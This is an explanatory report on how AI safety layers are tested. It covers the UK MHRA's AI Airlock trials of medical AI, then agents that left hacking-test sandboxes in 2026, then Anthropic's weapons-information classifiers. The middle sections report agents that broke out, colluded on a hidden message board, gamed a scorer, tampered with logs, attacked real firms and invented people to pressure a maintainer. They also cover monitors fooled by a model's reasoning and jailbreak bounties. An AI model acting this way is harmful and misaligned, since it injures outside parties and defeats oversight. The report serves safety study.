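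AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o on questions drawn from NICE guidance and the British National Formulary, a reference book on medicines. The participating doctors did not know which system they were using. An early version of SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 413 answers, against 6 in 80 for ChatGPT-4o. But it failed to answer 35 of the 413 questions (8.5%) even though the information existed, partly because strict safety rules made it worse at handling unfamiliar wording.

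AutoMedica added drug information to the library and tested again. SmartGuideline failed to answer 5 of 436 questions and again produced no hallucinations. ChatGPT-4o failed to answer 3 and hallucinated in 23. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

The 23 to 0 result also overstates the gap between the two systems. MHRA reports that 12 of ChatGPT-4o's hallucinations involved broadly correct information that the source did not support, while 7 involved factual errors, with some overlap. The questions favoured SmartGuideline too, because they came from the kind of guidance it searches. OncoFlow, a cancer tool in the same pilot that also retrieves guidelines, had a hallucination rate of 3.4% and tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

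AutoMedica gave unanswered questions the lowest severity score, reasoning that a doctor cannot act on an answer that does not exist. That score seems too low. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". A doctor might conclude that no criteria exist, or rely on memory. The MHRA recommended that guidance encourage retrieval. It also recommended that makers retest the whole product after any adjustment, in case a fix for hallucinations increases omissions.

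### A note-taker with two safety layers

TORTUS transcribes a consultation and uses an LLM to draft the clinical note, which the clinician must review. The clinician can also type extra information into a context box. TORTUS has two automated safety layers. The Context Guardrail screens the typed text for instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The Shell checks the draft note against the transcript and the typed text, then removes or rewrites anything they do not support.

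The company switched each layer on and off to measure its effect alone and in combination with the others. IMDA recommends this kind of component test. The company used 100 simulated consultations, then live ones in a shadow test.

The standard was "drift" from documentation towards clinical decision-making. Software split each note into short passages and picked out those that the consultation did not support. An LLM judge then answered three questions about each unsupported passage: could it change a diagnosis, change a prescription, or affect a clinical decision in some other way? One yes was enough to mark the whole note as drifting. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives these shares of notes with drift:

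| Layers switched on | Virtual consultations | Live consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% (probably a misprint) |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

In the virtual test, the guardrail alone left 75% of the drifting notes and the Shell alone left 23%. If the two worked independently, together they would cut the share of drifting notes from 56% to about 10% (0.56 × 0.75 × 0.23), which matches the result. But in TORTUS's statistical model, which used the share of drifting passages within each note, each layer helped less when the other was on.

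In live use, only the Shell had a significant effect. TORTUS found that the guardrail made no significant difference. The 30% reported for the guardrail alone would suggest an improvement, but that figure may be wrong, because its standard deviation of 0.49 fits a share of about 40%, which would agree with TORTUS's finding.

The most likely reason is that the guardrail was rarely needed. TORTUS had inserted a test prompt into every virtual consultation, whereas real clinicians typed something into the box in only 15% of consultations and rarely tried to redirect the system. The MHRA concludes that manufacturers who rely on adversarial tests may prepare for rare conditions and miss the variety that occurs in practice. But a shadow test with cooperative clinicians reveals almost nothing about how the guardrail would perform against someone determined to misuse the system.

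Even with both layers on, a fifth of live notes had some drift. Many of these cases may be minor, because the judge's third question is broad. In one example, the note recorded that the clinician had advised seeking help if symptoms worsened, but the clinician had not said this. In the virtual test with both layers on, 0.3% of notes had drift involving a diagnosis and 1% had drift involving a prescription.

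TORTUS also measured precision, the share of passages in a note that the consultation supported. In live use, precision rose from 0.970 to 0.989 with both layers on. The company did not report recall, which would show how much relevant information the notes left out. A layer that deletes text can improve precision while making a note less complete. The Shell and the precision score both compare the note with its sources, so they might miss the same errors. The tests did not measure the clinician's review, the last layer before a note enters the patient's record.

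### What a product is for

Under UK device law, a product's intended purpose is the maker's statement of what it is for. This statement determines whether the product is a medical device, which risk class it belongs to, and what evidence the maker needs. Makers themselves certify most devices in Class I, the lowest class. For higher classes, an independent organisation called an approved body checks the evidence.

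TORTUS is in Class I because its stated purpose is documentation. The company argues that drift can move such a product into Class IIa, the next class up. However, a product's class depends on what its maker intends it to do, not on its errors. An invented diagnosis in a note is therefore a fault to control, while a feature designed to suggest diagnoses could change the class. A clinician reading the note may not be able to tell whether a diagnosis came from an error or from such a feature.

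The same question arose with Numan's coach, Nu, although nothing had malfunctioned. Numan describes Nu as a wellbeing product that gives general advice on diet, exercise and habits. In a workshop, the company presented possible additions, including explanations of a patient's blood tests and a long-term memory of their health. Participants accepted general advice as wellbeing support but saw personal explanations of blood tests as closer to a medical device. The MHRA notes that individually low-risk features can together change a product's function.

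The participants also gave weight to disclaimers and wording when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but looked mainly at what a product did when they considered specific ones. The MHRA therefore advises makers to treat intended purpose as a duty for the whole life of the product, and to review new features together instead of one by one.

### Monitoring after launch

One-time approval works best for products that stay the same after testing. An AI product can change when its maker edits a prompt, a supplier updates the underlying model, or a hospital buys a new scanner. Its users' behaviour can change too. Workshop participants expected clinicians to check TORTUS's notes less carefully as they came to trust them, which would weaken the human safety layer even if the software stayed the same.

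Medical device manufacturers must already monitor their products after launch, and regulations made in 2024 strengthened that duty. According to the MHRA, clinicians and manufacturers underuse the official reporting channels. These channels are also better suited to reporting identifiable incidents than a slow decline in a device's performance.

Newton's Tree, the fourth company in the pilot, tried continuous monitoring with a dashboard called FAMOS. It tracks the quality of an AI system's input images, the system's outputs, and how often staff agree with those outputs. The company tested it with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. Over time, readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable.

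The MHRA's summary calls the Glasgow pattern over-reliance, but the case study says only that it may suggest a susceptibility to over-reliance. The case study's cautious wording is better. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and their sessions included nights and early mornings. Leeds had three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, all working in office hours. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of inexperience and tiredness, and a single reader might account for the trend. Rising agreement could also mean that the trainees had learned when the AI was right. The analysis was also unfinished. The MHRA mentions 180 reviewed reports, while the plan predicted a sample of nearly 3,000 patients.

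Someone must also decide how large a change should trigger action. This is hardest for rare conditions such as those Eye2Gene covers. Suppose a clinic uses a tool on 50 patients with a disease each year, and the share it misses doubles from 10% to 20%. If the maker investigates after 10 or more misses in a year, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal years, but it will overlook the decline in about 44% of years at the higher rate. Detecting a decline in Eye2Gene is harder still, because genetic tests are often inconclusive and the maker may not know which results were misses.

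Overall figures can also hide poor results for a smaller group. DeepX explored how to monitor its skin-lesion tool across skin tones when British data on darker skin are scarce. Workshop participants asked whether data from abroad could fill the gap, and how to improve results for one group without worsening them for another.

### Changes agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a maker may make after approval without a new assessment. The maker and the approved body agree on these changes, the evidence each one needs, the thresholds it must meet, and how to reverse it.

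The plan for Safe Summarisation shows how this could work. Suppose NHS England wants to replace the LLM that drafts discharge summaries:

1. Staff decide how significant the change is. A newer model from the same family might count as minor, while one that reasons in a different way might count as major.
2. They identify the measures that the change could affect, such as the hallucination rate and completeness.
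3. They test the new model against the thresholds for those measures, and a person must sign off the result. If the model misses a threshold, the change does not go ahead.
4. After release, they monitor the same measures, which can lead them to pause further changes or revise the plan.

Safe Summarisation's tests also confirmed that an LLM judge is not enough as the only check, so clinicians need to calibrate the automated scores.

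The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. MHRA reports that DeepX considered using a plan to reduce, in stages, how often a clinician confirms the AI's result. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals withdraws doctors' review in a similar way. DeepX's model would stay the same, but a mistake would be more likely to reach a patient. Panakeia improved the data and model behind PANProfiler without changing its purpose or risk class, and current guidance did not make clear whether that counted as a significant change.

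UK law did not formally provide for these plans during Phase 2. Draft regulations published in 2026 would introduce them, but only for products that an approved body oversees, which excludes Class I devices such as TORTUS. A plan also cannot cover changes the maker does not know about, such as the unannounced model version switches in Yang's tests.

### Who checked the results

The companies ran the virtual and real-world tests themselves. In the pilot, the MHRA's team did not see the test datasets or review the products' technical files. In Phase 2, the companies also wrote the case studies, which the MHRA says do not represent its policy. The MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the companies did all the analysis.

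An independent check might have caught some errors. Besides the probable misprint, TORTUS reports that 12% of virtual notes had drift in the "other" category with both layers on, but that only 10% had drift of any kind, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Neither error affects the main finding about the Shell, but a regulator certifying the product would need to resolve both.

The MHRA commissioned an evaluation of each phase. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham led the pilot study, which included 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Participants found the process open and collaborative but said that the short schedule limited the depth of testing. The research agency Woodnewton evaluated Phase 2 and found that participants were also very satisfied. Some thought the workshops were too theoretical or dominated by people with regulatory expertise, and technical experts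 wanted 6 to 12 months for testing. The most consistent request was for the programme to produce clearer guidance and policy changes. Neither evaluation was designed to measure whether the Airlock had made any product safer.

### From the Airlock to wider use

On 10 September 2026, the MHRA published the recommendations of its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which had drawn on the Airlock's findings. One recommendation is to give new AI devices provisional authorisation, modelled on a learner driver's licence, and full approval only after the maker has proved the device safe in real use (Mills, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, 2026). This would be a staged rollout controlled by the regulator. The government accepted all 44 recommendations (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*,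 2026). The MHRA also opened applications for Phase 3 of the Airlock, which will focus on monitoring after launch.

Two newer schemes extend the Airlock's work. In September, the MHRA announced a partnership with Manchester University NHS Trust to test innovations in real NHS settings, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA partners with Manchester NHS on health innovation sandbox* (2026). If those tests track patient outcomes, they could provide evidence that the Airlock's tests could not, because the Airlock kept AI output away from care decisions.

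On 23 November, the MHRA and NICE launched a separate Airlock for AI in mental health, as part of a programme funded by the Wellcome charity. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults said they had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of those chatbots may count as medical devices, but a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose would probably fall outside device law, even if many distressed people use it.

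## Test environments that leaked into real systems in 2026

The AI Airlock protected patients during its tests by ensuring that nobody acted on a product's output. That precaution doesn't work for agents, which take actions themselves, often for hours. To test whether an agent could hack into a company, developers put it in a simulated computer network called a cyber range and rely on a technical barrier to keep it there. In 2026, agents from several companies reached real organisations during such tests.

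The barrier around the agent either had a hole or had never been closed. Better barriers would fix that problem, but they would not stop agents from treating the real systems they reach as part of the exercise, as these agents often did.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were working on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises.

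METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

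METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts, including one from The Decoder, said they did it to steal solutions. METR's conclusion fits with the fact that the agents already had a way to cheat. METR also estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken in the intended way, so many agents could not have passed honestly.

OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the sandboxes were cut off from the outside world and from each other. The connections between sandboxes also undermine the test's results. If agents can share discoveries, one agent's success may change the results of hundreds of others, and a set of 1,200 runs would then provide less evidence than 1,200 independent runs. The records were also unreliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were falsified. Singh and colleagues' threat model for sandboxes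 covers this kind of damage as well as harm to the outside world.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. The team could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, so it could not measure how often that model would repeat the behavior. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

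Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in a longer assessment in September. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

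| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's systems and read one person's details | Used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user records and, in one run, deleted an account | Lost access, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
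| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database | Ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's system | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Anthropic had told the Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Neither company had fully checked the connections beforehand or monitored the logs closely enough during the tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not have to break through anything to get online.

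Some of the incidents went undetected for months. Anthropic found the first three on 24 July, though the earliest of them had happened in April. A fourth, from January, came to light in August. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed the activity.

Random sampling would probably have missed these incidents. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were part of an incident, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. Even the full review missed a batch of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as severe.

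### What the models took to be real

Researchers usually worry about evaluation awareness because a model that believes it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. The danger in Anthropic's incidents was the opposite. The models were right that they were in a test, but three of the four wrongly treated real systems as simulated or built for the exercise, and attacked them.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they had been told. It revised this view in September after finding that Mythos 5 had explained away a great deal of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic also acknowledged relying too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

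Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the original model clearly identified new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether the output came from a real system, while the original model often didn't mention the question.

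A fairer measure is to pause the transcript at different points and ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although the evidence had grown stronger.

Anthropic then edited the transcript and replayed it to see what would have stopped the model. Adding more signs that the target was real, just before the model decided to publish, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still published in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only a plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

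When Anthropic paused Opus 4.7's transcript and asked, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% that it was authorised to access the company's system. Telling this model what was off limits worked better than giving it evidence that the company was real. Adding a record of the company's years in business made almost no difference, while a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

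None of Anthropic's original instructions specified which systems were in scope. Adding a sentence to do so would be easy, but if it appears only at the start, its effect may not last through runs as long as the real ones, which took between 10 and 34 hours. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

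The barrier and the model's training were supposed to be separate safety layers, but they shared a weakness. The statement that there was no internet access did no harm while the barrier held, but gave the model a reason to dismiss contrary evidence once the barrier was open. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance that both would fail.

Anthropic also found a possible contributing cause in how it trained Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, only one of which practised on tasks where the right response was to accept that the task was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the difference was within the usual variation. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing those tasks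 a mistake. The released version's training also differed in other ways, so the missing tasks may not explain all of the difference between the two versions.

### Realism against containment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave AI agents internet access during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

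The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 cases, in 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other case, in 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for others, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but preventing it had depended on the vigilance of someone who had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff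 stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. If testers cut the agent off, it may fail for reasons that would not stop a real attacker, and the test will underestimate the danger. But with the connection open, any action outside the exercise affects real people. Nobody can build a complete copy of the internet, which would avoid both problems, and the model may detect that it is in a test from the gaps in a partial copy.

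A more realistic test environment also makes it harder for a model to recognise a real system if the barrier fails. Cyber ranges often contain convincing details, so, as Anthropic points out, a realistic target is not clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise. Anthropic also suspects that training its models largely in simulated settings biases them towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

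AISI now requires a reason for giving a test internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding finer controls on network traffic, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved within its scope. The last change may matter as much as the others because a faulty prompt had led some of AISI's agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going outside the task. Similarly, the early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going.

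### Which safety layers would have caught the agents

The models in these tests ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests. Testers remove these filters to measure what the model itself can do, so these are component tests in the sense used earlier. Without the filters, only the barrier and the model's own training remain to prevent harm.

Anthropic checked how some of its other safety layers would have handled its first three incidents. The layers included the hacking filters in its public products; auto mode, which checks each action that its coding agent, Claude Code, proposes; and the offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards.

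| Safety layer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking filters | Flags over 40% of turns | Flags over 40% of turns | Flags over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags the incident, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

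The hacking filters would have ended all three runs, because one flagged turn ends a run. They would also have ended almost any legitimate hacking test, because the exercise instructions trigger them. Google's default filters caused the same problem in the Singapore trials.

The offline monitor, an LLM, missed the most serious incident because it read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written there that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. For the research model, however, the reasoning revealed the incident. Combining a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that doesn't would probably catch more than using two copies of either.

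METR had a similar problem in its OpenAI investigation. It relied on OpenAI's own models to read most of the transcripts, and one of those models described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms.

Anthropic says its newer monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents and stop a run as soon as a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic built them after the first incidents, so this shows that they can recognise a known problem but is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one.

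### A hardened test network in December

A test's set-up also limits what its result means. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on the institute's hardest range so far, which imitates the well-secured network of a fictional research company. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

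GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. If the runs were independent, 12 straight successes give 95% confidence that the true success rate on this range is at least 78%. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a weaker AISI range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

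The result is impressive, but several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists them from AISI's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

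Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget, better tools or a human partner might have improved the results. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an attacker could easily afford to spend more. The network also had no real users or legacy systems, which can give intruders an easier way in.

The test therefore gives strong evidence that these models, without safeguards, can get through a small, hardened network on their own when nobody is actively defending it. It gives no direct evidence about what customers could do with the public versions, which have safeguards on. It also doesn't show whether a company's security staff would notice an intruder during those 15 hours. AISI had said that models in its earlier ranges were not penalized for setting off alerts, so they had little reason to avoid detection.

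These limits matter because developers base decisions on such results. One of OpenAI's criteria for rating a model's hacking ability "Critical" is that the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The AISI test comes close to meeting this criterion. Whether it fully does depends partly on whether a network with nobody defending it can count as hardened.

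### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic also rebuilt its incidents as simulations to see how newer models would behave. An AI tester simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside company's simulated system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

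This makes the 31% and 33% hard to interpret. They overstate the danger if the newer models would have stopped at a real target, but they are a serious warning if the models would have mistaken a real target for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did. A simulation cannot show which is true, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation will always be right.

Anthropic is trying to make its simulations more convincing, but many clues can reveal that they aren't real. For example, AI writes the messages from supposed colleagues, and they may read that way. AISI reported in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite precautions against this.

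The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models don't always do better. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

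### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid some of these clues by building tests from real conversations instead of invented ones. OpenAI has done this with past ChatGPT conversations, in tests that it calls production evaluations. A replay test of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The developer takes a sample of past conversations that it has permission to use and removes personal details.
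2. It cuts each conversation off just before one of the old model's answers.
3. The new model writes an answer in its place.
4. A grader, usually another LLM, checks the new answers for a particular fault, such as a false claim to have completed a task.
5. The share of faulty answers becomes the forecast. After release, the developer grades a sample of new conversations in the same way and compares the two rates.

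Suppose 20 of 10,000 replayed answers contain the fault, so the forecast is 0.2%. If the rate after release is 0.6%, people may be using the new model differently, for instance by giving it harder tasks. That is more likely than a problem with the grader, which marked both samples.

Replay suits ordinary chat because the user's messages are genuine and the test needs only one new answer. Long agent tasks are harder to replay. If the old agent opened one file and the new agent opens another, the recording does not contain the second file. The tester must then either stop after one step or have another model invent the result, which brings back the artificial environment that replay was meant to avoid.

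Anthropic's replays of its incident transcripts show that a model's next step can poorly predict its behaviour over a full run. When replayed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the malicious package, Opus 5 refused to continue in 100% of replays and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%. In the full simulations, however, both did severe harm in about a third of runs. The two tests measure different things, because the simulations lasted much longer and included a tester that encouraged misbehaviour. But a developer who had run only the replays might have concluded that Opus 5 no longer had the problem.

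The results also depended on which transcript was replayed. In replays of the internal research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never stopped, while Mythos 5 stopped about 38% of the time. Each replay also begins with another model's actions, which the new model might never have taken itself or might continue simply because they are already under way.

Replays can correct a false impression, however. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may well have been luck.

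Replay tests also cover new uses poorly, because the sample contains only what people asked of earlier models. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within its scope. Replaying ordinary conversations would probably not have produced one. If a new model can work unaided for 30 hours and its predecessor could for only one, the old records will contain no examples of what happens after the first hour.

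## Public challenges and live traffic in testing Anthropic's weapons-information filters

Ordinary conversations contain few serious attempts to get help with a weapon, so replaying them cannot show whether a safety layer would stop one. Anthropic has also tested its weapons-information filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, by paying people to attack them and by running them on live traffic to see how many requests they would block. The filters are a horizontal layer that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

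### How the filters work

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic built the first ones:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about content. The rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
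2. A model without refusal training writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds harmless examples from outside contractors and trains two language models on the collection, one to check users' messages and one to check answers.

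Most of the training examples are synthetic, so Anthropic can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples. The filters may still do badly on requests unlike the training examples.

The input filter checks the user's message before the model answers. The output filter then scores the growing answer after every token, which is a word or part of one. The score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and if it passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Because a single high score ends the answer for good, Anthropic trained the filter, in the later stages of training, to predict harm from the highest score so far, p = max σ(z), where z is the raw score at each token up to that point and σ converts it to a probability. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

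### A bounty without a winner

Anthropic first tested a prototype of the filters through a bug bounty. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 actively took part over two months. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. An LLM compared each answer with those of an unprotected model, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well.

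Participants sent in 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and self-reported hours, which may be too high.

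The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate too high for a commercial product. The bounty showed that filters could withstand this group of attackers when usefulness was not a constraint.

A bounty measures how much effort it takes to make a system fail under the bounty's own rules, and those rules can greatly affect the result. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of questions might have produced a winner. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading instead of defeating the filters, for example with very long answers that earned points through volume. Some of the counted successes were therefore probably of little use to anyone planning harm.

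The bounty also exposed a fault outside the filters. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that the system had kept sending the user up to 128 tokens after the output filter raised an alarm. A test of the filter alone would have recorded a correct detection, so finding the fault required testing the whole system.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on:

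| Layers | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both filters | 0.5% |

The output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input filter. The rates don't apply to other attacks. Participants had often reworded the questions so heavily that even the unprotected model seldom gave a harmful answer.

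### An automated test and a smaller filter

Anthropic next built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, ran on smaller models and had a much longer list of permitted content. In tests with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

To estimate false alarms, the researchers used a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Because a filter can hardly do anything except add refusals, the increase was almost certainly real, although Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. Its size is uncertain, since 19 in 5,000, treated as a simple count, is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.6%.

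The best figures from these tests come from different versions of the system. The version that withstood the bounty refused 44% of traffic. The version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points was not tested in the bounty. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, and nobody had designed attacks against that version either.

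### The public demonstration

People can adapt to a filter in ways that synthetic prompts cannot. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get eight questions about chemical weapons past its filters. It reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The 339 may include only people who passed the first question, because Anthropic's chart gives the same number for that question.

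Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had not originally planned to offer prizes and announced them on the third day, so the late successes may partly reflect the money as well as the time participants had spent learning.

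The difference between the bounty's zero universal jailbreaks and the demonstration's one could easily be due to chance. If people found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's average rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in the bounty's 4,720 hours would be about 28%. This calculation treats discoveries as random, which they aren't really, because attackers learn as they go.

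The demonstration also depended on an automated grader, a Claude model, which refused to assess about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second grading attempt. That error would barely affect an average, but it could matter in a contest where a single success changes the main result. Anthropic therefore regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

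### The January 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported further attacks on a system with separate input and output filters. Participants found four universal jailbreaks and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Each filter checked one side of the conversation, so neither could reliably recognise harm that depended on both.

The replacement checks the question and answer together, in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the main model's activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway as it writes. In its simplest form, the probe estimates harm as σ(Wᵀψ + b), where ψ is the activations and W and b are learned in training. The probe also averages its raw scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

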